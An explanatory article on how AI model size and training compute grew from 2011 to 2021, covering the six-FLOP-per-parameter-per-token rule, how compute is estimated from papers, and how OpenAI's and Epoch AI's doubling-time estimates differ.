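# The growth of AI model size and training compute, 2011 to 2021

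## What model size and training compute measure

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These numbers usually start out random, and a procedure called training adjusts them slightly, example after example, until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in its final training run.

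In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. By the end of 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA had built a model with 530 billion parameters, which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes.

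### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network that estimates the price of a flat from two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the number of bedrooms. Between the inputs and the output it has two intermediate values, called hidden units. Each input feeds both hidden units, and each hidden unit feeds the output. That makes six connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The six weights are the network's parameters. (Most real networks also add a constant to each unit, which is one more parameter per unit and hardly changes the total.)

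The forward pass turns inputs into an output. Suppose the flat has one bathroom and two bedrooms. With the starting weights in the table below, the first hidden unit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The output is then 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, or $300,000 if the unit is hundreds of thousands of dollars. Real networks also apply a simple function to each hidden value, often one that replaces negative values with zero. That function would change nothing here because both hidden values are positive.

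Now suppose the flat sold for $400,000, so the output is off by −1. The backward pass carries this error back through the network and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error measure (here half the squared difference) changes as that weight changes. It first computes the gradient of each of the two output weights, which is −1 times the hidden value that feeds it. It then computes each hidden unit's share of the error by multiplying −1 by the weight joining that unit to the output, which gives −2 and −0.5. Multiplying these shares by the inputs gives the remaining four gradients. Training then moves every weight a small step against its gradient, here by a hundredth of the gradient.

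| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.52 |
| Bedrooms to hidden unit 1 | 0.25 | −4 | 0.29 |
| Bathrooms to hidden unit 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.005 |
| Bedrooms to hidden unit 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 2 | −1 | 2.01 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | 0.5 | −2 | 0.52 |

With the new weights the same flat comes out at about 3.26, closer to 4 than before.

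A training run repeats this cycle many times. In practice, it adds up the gradients from a batch of many examples before it changes the weights. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-3's run processed 300 billion tokens in batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens each, so it changed the weights roughly 94,000 times. The 300 billion total counts a token again each time the run processed it. Brown and colleagues went over Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of their filtered web text.

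### Units and growth rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Papers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" interchangeably for the count and the rate, and some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single "multiply-add". Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large dataset of AI models, counts one multiply-add as two FLOP in its documentation, *Estimation*, and chip makers usually quote speeds the same way. Overlooking this convention puts an estimate off by a factor of two.

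Because the totals are unwieldy, OpenAI's papers of the period often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the work done by a machine that sustains 10^15 operations a second for a whole day:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

An NVIDIA V100, the chip used to train GPT-3, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, so eight of them running at peak speed would perform one petaflop/s-day of computation in a day. In practice they always run slower than that, and the difference substantially affects estimates of compute based on chip time.

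An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth over several orders of magnitude is easiest to compare as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. If something grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by g^(m/12) after m months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for m gives

doubling time in months = 12 / log2(g)

where log2(g) is just the number of doublings that fit into g. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so growth of 4x a year means a doubling every 6 months. A factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. In the other direction, a doubling time of two years is growth of only 1.4x a year. Modest-looking differences in doubling time compound brutally: nine years at 4x a year multiply a quantity by about 260,000, and nine years at 10x a year multiply it by a billion.

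### Six operations per parameter per token

For most large language models there is a short formula for training compute, and the flat-price network already contains it. Follow a single weight through one forward and one backward pass:

- In the forward pass, one multiplication (incoming value times weight) and one addition (of the product to the receiving unit's running total). That is 2 FLOP.
- In the backward pass, one multiplication to get the weight's own gradient and one addition to put it into the total for the batch. Another 2.
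- Also in the backward pass, one multiplication to hand the error on to the earlier unit and one addition to that unit's running total. Another 2.

Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Scaling*, a University of Washington lecture, count it this way, one weight at a time. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gets the same answer for a whole layer at once. A layer with P inputs and M outputs is a table of P × M weights, and pushing B tokens through it takes 2 × B × P × M operations forward, the same again for the gradients of the weights, and the same again for the errors that go back to the previous layer. Since P × M is the layer's parameter count, the sum over all layers is

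training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this count for their OpenAI experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it has been the standard shortcut since. For GPT-3, it gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters and reported 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

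The rule is an approximation. Errors don't need to be passed back beyond the first layer, so that layer takes 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6. This matters in the flat-price network, where four of the six weights are in the first layer, but barely matters in a deep network. Epoch AI worked through the cases and then checked them with a profiler, a tool that logs a chip's operations. The backward pass took between one and three times as much compute as the forward pass, depending on the network, and close to twice as much in deep networks with large batches. The profiler miscounts some operations, which Epoch tried to correct by hand. Updating the weights also takes around 18 FLOP per parameter with Adam, the update method used for GPT-3, but this happens only once per batch and is negligible when spread over 3.2 million tokens.

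A compute count based on parameters also omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the same passage. GPT-3 is a transformer, as are nearly all large language models since 2017. The comparisons involve no parameters, and the compute they require rises with the length of the passage. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted share is the passage length divided by 12 times the width of the network. For GPT-3, which handled passages of 2,048 tokens and had a width of 12,288, the share is about 1.4%.

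A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. GPT-3's 96 layers each have about 12 × 12,288² weights, for a total of 173.9 billion, and its embeddings add about 0.6 billion. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of model size because the trends were cleaner without them. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3, but embeddings make up nearly a third of the 125 million parameters in the GPT-3 paper's smallest model.

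The language-model rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, so only the parameters used for each token count. The rule does not work for convolutional image networks like AlexNet, which slide small sets of weights across the picture and use each weight at many positions. In a 2018 OpenAI analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez counted 0.75 billion multiply-adds for one image in AlexNet's forward pass, or more than 12 per parameter. They multiplied this by 1.2 million images, 90 passes over the images, 2 FLOP per multiply-add, and a factor of 3 for forward and backward together, which gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Applying the language-model rule with images in place of tokens would give a figure about 12 times too low.

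Model size and training compute can grow at very different rates. GPT-3 had about 2,900 times as many parameters as AlexNet, but its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 670,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's.

### How size and compute come apart

Since compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, a small model trained on many tokens can use more compute than a large model trained on few. According to Brown and colleagues, RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, used slightly more compute than one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, which had six times as many parameters. RoBERTa-Base was trained on 2,000 billion tokens, and the GPT-3 version on 300 billion.

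| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 2,000 billion | 1.50 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 300 billion | 1.37 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,340 billion | 5.63 × 10^23 |

The last two rows, which come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), show a deliberate test of the same trade. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model of 2021, to train a model a quarter of the size on about four times as much data. The resulting model, Chinchilla, has far fewer parameters than GPT-3 but used 1.8 times as much training compute. The models also differ in the number of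 training tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at between 1 and 2 for GPT-3 and Gopher, and at 20 for Chinchilla.

Amodei and Hernandez tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it was the most likely of the three to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Parameter counts, though, are easier to find and better suited to headlines.

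The usual definition of training compute counts only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) uses this definition, mainly because researchers rarely publish how much compute they used on earlier trial runs and failed attempts. The definition also excludes running the finished model for its users. That requires only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 would have to process some 900 billion tokens in use to match its training compute.

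### Memory and chip time

Size and compute also place demands on different resources. Every parameter has to be stored in a chip's memory during training, along with the values used to update it. Farhadi and Pratt count 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps, and often 4 more for a higher-precision copy of the weight, up to 16 bytes in all. At that rate GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes. The largest GPUs of 2021 held 80 gigabytes, so it would take 35 of them to store these values. Training also needs memory for the intermediate values of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again.

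Even models much smaller than GPT-3 were too large for one chip's memory. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 1.2 billion parameters fit on one chip, but a model with 8 billion had to be split across eight.

Doubling the number of training tokens doubles the chip time but not the memory needed for parameters, whereas doubling the number of parameters, with the same number of tokens, doubles both. For this reason, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, treat memory and chip time as separate obstacles. A developer can get around the memory limit of a single chip by moving parameters between the chip and the host computer's memory, but the chip must still perform all the operations. They estimate that this would take one V100 about 288 years for GPT-3.

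## How the training compute of a published model is estimated

Brown and colleagues published the training compute of GPT-3, but few other researchers did the same for their models during the decade. Charts of the trend therefore rely mostly on estimates reconstructed from details in the papers. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez, describes two ways to make these estimates, and most later estimates use one or the other.

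### Counting operations or chip time

The first method counts operations:

training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × training examples × passes over the data

The factor of 3 covers both the forward and backward passes, as in the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The method requires knowing the network's design and the amount of training data, but not the hardware.

The second method works from the hardware alone:

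training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves during training. It falls short of 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Authors seldom reported utilisation, so Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on their own experience.

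AlexNet's creators published enough for both methods. They trained it for "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Taking 5.5 days of 86,400 seconds gives

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, close to the 0.0054 that Amodei and Hernandez got for AlexNet by counting operations.

Agreement this close owes something to luck. Their count implies that the two cards ran at about 31% of peak speed, very near the assumed 33%. With the 50% that they assumed for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, the chip-time figure for AlexNet would have been 0.0087. They also worked out both figures for several other systems:

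| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger figure divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural architecture search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

In neural architecture search, a program looks for a good network design by training thousands of candidates. Two methods give different estimates of the compute used in one such search. The first counts operations, assuming 12,800 candidate networks that each make 50 passes over 50,000 images at 10 billion multiply-adds per image. The second uses chip time, assuming 800 GPUs running for 28 days at 33% of peak speed, and gives a figure about 40% higher. The two estimates would match if the GPUs had run at about 24% of peak speed, or if the average candidate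 had needed 40% more operations.

Some points on OpenAI's 2018 chart depend on much rougher guesses. For a neural translation system, Amodei and Hernandez had the chip time of a research model but wanted to estimate the compute for the production model, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and made one pass over it instead of ten. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. They used the geometric mean, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The choice of multiplier alone could make this estimate wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

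### When the hardware details are missing

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide, recommends counting operations where possible because utilisation is hard to determine. If a paper does not name the chip used, the guide suggests inferring it from the developer (Google tends to use its own TPUs) or using the average peak speed of the hardware in that year's papers. Epoch AI calculated these averages from only 35 publications.

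The number format used in training can affect the estimate even more than the chip. Many chips work much faster on 16-bit numbers than on more precise 32-bit ones. In Epoch AI's averages for 2018, peak speed was about 9 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so a wrong guess would put an estimate off by a factor of about 12. The guide's default is 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for large corporate models after that, since companies had engineers to optimise their training runs. Most of the few PhD students Epoch AI asked said they did not try to optimise theirs.

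OpenAI disclosed, for example, that training Image GPT, its 2020 image-generating model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and that utilisation was 30%. Multiplying the chip time by the peak speed and the utilisation gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

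Measured utilisation varies widely. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% in its own tests of image networks on single GPUs, and it cites 25% for GPT-3 and 43% to 52% for the large language models of Narayanan and colleagues. It recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. However, in the summary of its 2022 trend study, Epoch AI wrote that it had often assumed 10%, which gives an estimate one-third as large as an assumption of 30% would.

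### Margins of error

Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3 for systems since 2012. For the older systems it added in 2019, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI expected most of its estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, partly because the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7 in the few cases where it compared them. This check is weakest for the systems with the poorest documentation, because it requires enough published information to use both methods.

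In its 2022 study of 123 systems, Epoch AI included this uncertainty in the confidence intervals for its doubling times. It used a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data, in this case 1,000 times. In each round, it also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 that was equally likely to be above or below 1. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time and converted the slope into a doubling time. The confidence interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the 1,000 doubling times.

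Independent errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. Suppose compute really grew a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. If the first estimate is half the true value and the last is twice the true value, growth appears to be about 22 doublings, and the estimated doubling time is only 9% too short.

Errors that drift in one direction over the years are more serious, and the random factors do not account for them. Epoch AI noted in its guide signs that utilisation at the top laboratories was rising quickly, with Google reaching 56.5% for its language model LaMDA. If estimators assume constant utilisation while the real figure rises, their chip-time estimates understate the growth in training compute.

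### Compute that the figures leave out

Researchers commonly train many versions of a model to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers. Epoch AI leaves these trial runs out of its estimates, partly because someone reproducing the model needs only the final run. This can leave out a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Amodei and Hernandez also ignored ensembles, in which developers train several models and combine their outputs.

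The boundary of what counts as training compute is somewhat arbitrary. The total for the neural architecture search includes all 12,800 candidates because the automated search was the method under study. If a researcher had tried out designs by hand, only the last one would have counted. Epoch AI's current rules also add the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer used as a component, even if another group trained it.

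In late 2026, Epoch AI's database had training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%, and parameter counts for 64%. Just 63 models had a figure for utilisation in the usual sense, which counts only the operations that contribute to training the model.

### Which models count

Amodei and Hernandez plotted only about 15 systems. They chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Their chart therefore shows the high end of training compute in the field. The original 2017 transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, and OpenAI left it out of the trend and listed it separately among important results that used modest compute.

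Epoch AI's 2022 study included a wider range of systems. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major improvement on earlier results or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those. They then excluded five systems whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. Such low-compute systems often came from relatively new domains like poker or hide-and-seek.

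Epoch AI also separated out a group of unusually large models. It first picked these by eye from the chart, then set a statistical threshold to match its picks. It acknowledged that other divisions would be reasonable, and tests with lower thresholds changed the doubling times only slightly.

The study relied on academic publications, so it had less information about systems that companies kept private. Epoch AI listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons growth among the largest systems seemed to slow after 2016. If so, the data understate recent growth. The study also covered only work in English, but this was expected to cause little distortion because most research is published in English.

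Epoch AI thought that the preference for notable models, which tend to be large and recent, made measured growth slower, because compute had been rising more slowly among the largest recent models than among the rest. Its regressions support this only for the later years. Including the largest models lengthens the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 from 5.9 to 6.7 months, but the doubling time for 2010 to 2022 is 5.6 months with or without them. Over the longer period, the large models presumably also raise the recent end of the trend line, which makes growth look faster and cancels out the slowing effect.

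Adding obscure papers evenly across the years would lower the whole line without changing its slope. In practice, recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones. The current database is much denser for recent work. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists 1,801 language models since 2018 but only 131 from 2010 to 2018, and describes coverage before 2010 as "quite sparse".

The notability rules have also changed. The citation threshold is now 5,000, and a model can also qualify by having more than a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. The cost rule selects models on almost the same quantity that the trend is meant to measure. Since results from 2012 to 2014 typically used between one and eight GPUs, this rule can add expensive models only towards the end of the decade, which should make growth look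 somewhat faster. Epoch AI also defines frontier models in two ways, as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release and, in its guide to the database fields, as the top five.

### Estimates without published details

Estimators have less information about recent models than about those from the decade up to 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

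Epoch AI still uses a developer's own compute figure if there is one, then prefers counting operations to chip time. When neither method is possible, it may work backwards from a known training cost or from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. It labels each record by its uncertainty, and since June 2024 the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives examples of the evidence behind each label:

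| Label | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer published the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The compute of models with similar capabilities |

The top of the range for a speculative estimate is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example because its figure depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time.

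To estimate compute from benchmarks, Epoch AI gathers test scores for many models whose training compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce an undocumented model's score. As a check, it repeats the process with some of the scores held out.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores assumes that the developer was about as good at turning compute into performance as the developers of the comparison models. A laboratory with better training methods would reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency. Even so, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models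 had typically been too high. Epoch AI also advises leaving benchmark-based estimates out of any study of how performance depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

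## How fast training compute grew

Every measurement shows training compute growing much faster after about 2010 than before, but the measured rates vary widely. Published doubling times for parts of the decade range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Over five years, compute would grow roughly 200,000-fold if it doubled every 3.4 months, but only about sixfold if it doubled every two years.

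### Up to AlphaGo Zero and after it

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis of about 15 systems, Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

The two figures fit together. A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each, and AlphaGo Zero came out 61 months after AlexNet. Other doubling times give very different totals over the same period:

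| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 62 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 300,000x |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x | 1,900x |
| 9.9 months | 2.3x | 77x |
| 2 years | 1.4x | 6x |

OpenAI also described the trend as roughly tenfold growth each year. Over 62 months, even this slight rounding halves the total growth, from about 300,000x to about 150,000x.

In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron, a neural network from 1959. Training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. The booms and busts in AI funding over that half-century hardly show in the data.

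In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the 2018 chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have grown nearly 600-fold in the 31 months between the two models. Epoch AI summarises his result as a doubling time of more than two years.

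AlphaGo Zero raises OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate because it comes at the end of the period OpenAI measured, and lowers Lyzhov's estimate because it comes at the start of his.

### One trend or two

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 123 systems gave three growth rates instead of one:

| Period and models | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
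| 2010 to 2022, without the very large models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, very large models only | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The growth rate before 2010 agrees with OpenAI's. Choosing 2010 as the dividing line was a judgement, since compute did not jump in any particular year. Histories of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, often start with AlexNet in 2012. Epoch AI preferred 2010 because researchers had already trained networks as large or as deep as AlexNet on GPUs, and speech researchers were adopting deep learning between 2009 and 2012. Starting in 2012 instead barely changes the result.

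Training compute grew at similar rates in the two fields with the most data, doubling every 6.0 months across 25 vision systems and every 4.8 months across 36 language systems. For the 13 game-playing systems, the central estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months, but the data were so scattered that the uncertainty interval included a decline in compute.

In its summary of the study, Epoch AI wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Its own trend, a doubling every six months, gives a factor of only about 17 million over 12 years. The 10 billion figure presumably compares small models from 2010 with the largest from 2022.

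The group of very large models begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program. Epoch AI thought that large companies had started to spend much more on a few flagship projects than the earlier trend predicted. According to the paper's abstract, these models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, but according to its conclusion, they started at 100 to 1,000 times as much. The figures may differ because the gap narrowed over time. In the paper's fitted lines for 2016 to 2022, the very large models used about 1,300 times as much compute as the others at the start but only 30 times as much at the end, because compute grew faster among the smaller models.

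Epoch AI was not confident that the two groups were distinct. It named 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including the image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2.

### Why the doubling times differ

Epoch AI repeated its regression for only the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017. It used 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The larger sample therefore explains little of the disagreement. The choice of period matters much more, as shown by the doubling times below, with the number of systems in brackets.

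| Period | All systems | Without the very large models | Very large models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (31) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19), from September 2015 |

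Growth among all systems is faster in each of the two shorter periods than in the whole period because the trend lines are fitted separately and do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, or 20 times lower. A single line fitted to the whole period includes that drop, so it is flatter than either. The AlphaGo systems explain part of the drop because they raise the end of the earlier line, but there is still a fivefold drop without the very large models.

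The data are very scattered. In the two shorter regressions, time explains less than half of the variation in compute among all systems. Epoch AI's current list of notable models includes some from 2018 trained with about 10^15 FLOP and one trained with nearly 10^22. With a range that wide, a few models near either end of a short period can noticeably change the slope.

Epoch AI considered two explanations for its disagreement with OpenAI. One was that a single trend slowed after 2017, from doubling about every four months to about every five. The other was that there had always been two trends, which OpenAI mixed together because the very large models had only just appeared. Epoch AI favoured two trends, partly because a single trend fitted to the years up to 2017 did not continue and partly because it saw a sharp break in funding behind the very large models. This evidence only weakly supports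 treating those models as a separate category, because the researchers had first picked them out by eye. In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this category with its top-ten definition of frontier models.

### AlphaGo Zero as an outlier

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations and used its neural network to judge them. It played 4.9 million games in about three days of training, with 1,600 simulations per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college.

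If a game lasts about 200 moves, the total is roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, most of which need a forward pass through the network. Choosing a move in a position takes up to 1,600 forward passes, while learning from the position takes the equivalent of about three. If the network learned from each position about once, generating the games took around 500 times as much compute as learning from them.

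AlexNet learned from photographs that people had already taken and labelled, whereas DeepMind's run had to use compute to produce its own training data. OpenAI's factor of 300,000 is still a fair measure of the compute DeepMind used, but it is less informative about how much the compute used to train networks on existing data had grown.

In 2024, Epoch AI identified AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and the next model at a similar scale was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. They were also unusually expensive. Epoch AI cites rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

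The two systems have a large effect on trends among record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any model before them. For 2016 to 2022, Epoch AI's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without them, though its text gives the doubling time with them as a full year. The trend also fits the data much better without them, with time explaining 93% of the variation in compute rather than 66%.

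Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master, both less than a hundredth of the earlier estimates. Epoch AI gives no reason for the change there or in its log of changes to its documentation, which runs to July 2025. The new figures most likely leave out the simulated games. The database's definition of training compute, which Our World in Data reproduces, allows estimates based on "backpropagation gradient updates", the learning steps alone. A drop of several hundred times is also about what the rough calculation above would predict.

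With the new figure, training compute rose by a factor of about 1,400 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. This nearly matches Epoch AI's long-run rate, but OpenAI may still be right about the years before 2017. The same list gives 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016. That is 14,000 times AlexNet's compute after four years, or a doubling every 3.5 months. OpenAI's own estimate for GNMT involved a lot of guesswork, but it suggests that growth was very fast up to 2016 even without AlphaGo Zero.

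### The 2024 re-analysis

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. It found that compute had grown 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. At that rate compute doubles every 5.9 months, close to the 2022 result. Compute for frontier models, counted as the largest ten, grew faster, at 5.3x a year, or a doubling every 5.0 months. Counting the largest five or 20 instead hardly changed that rate.

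This seems to contradict the 2022 study, in which compute grew more slowly among the very large models than among the rest. The results differ mainly because the definition of a large model changed. The earlier group began in late 2015, when its models already used far more compute than the others, so its growth rate excluded the jump to that level. A running top ten goes back to 2010 and includes the jump. With the old definition and the new data, Epoch AI would have found that compute for the large models grew 3.7x a year instead of 5.3x.

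From 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2x a year among notable models and 6.9x a year among frontier models, so the gap between the largest models and the rest widened. The 3.2x rate is well below the 4.4x that the 2022 study found for 2010 to 2022. The later analysis behind the 3.2x figure covered a different period and many more models, and both differences could have affected the result.

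Epoch AI then tested whether growth at the frontier had slowed. It compared how well a straight line and a line with one bend fit the data on a logarithmic scale, using a score that penalises the bend for added complexity. Even without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the bent line scored better in practically all of 1,000 random resamples of the data, and it showed a slowdown. The best-fitting bend was in January 2018, though any date from late 2016 to mid-2019 was plausible, and growth after it was 4.2x a year. Including the two AlphaGo systems lowered the later rate to 3.3x, which exaggerated the slowdown.

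The size of the slowdown is less certain. Epoch AI also fitted a line that could jump to a new level as well as change slope. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, this fit gave growth of 4.8x a year after the break, much closer to the average for the whole period. For notable models as a whole, no more complicated line fit reliably better than a straight one, so there is no good evidence that growth slowed across the field.

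Training compute grew faster for language models than in the field as a whole because they started far below the frontier. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. In Epoch AI's list, training compute rises about 17,000-fold between GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-3 in May 2020. A trend line through OpenAI's flagship models alone would therefore exaggerate the field's growth.

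### The current figures

Epoch AI's headline estimate is now that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. The regression table on the same page gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, for 428 models up to September 2025. At these rates, compute doubles every 5.6 or 5.4 months, so the estimate has changed little since 2022, although the sample is more than four times as large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020.

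The same list shows the largest notable model of each year during the decade:

| Year | Model | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | CNN Committee | Handwritten digits | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | Images | 6.0 × 10^17 |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Language | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | Language | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Go | 3.8 × 10^20 |
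| 2016 | GNMT | Translation | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| 2017 | JFT | Images | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Images | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 |
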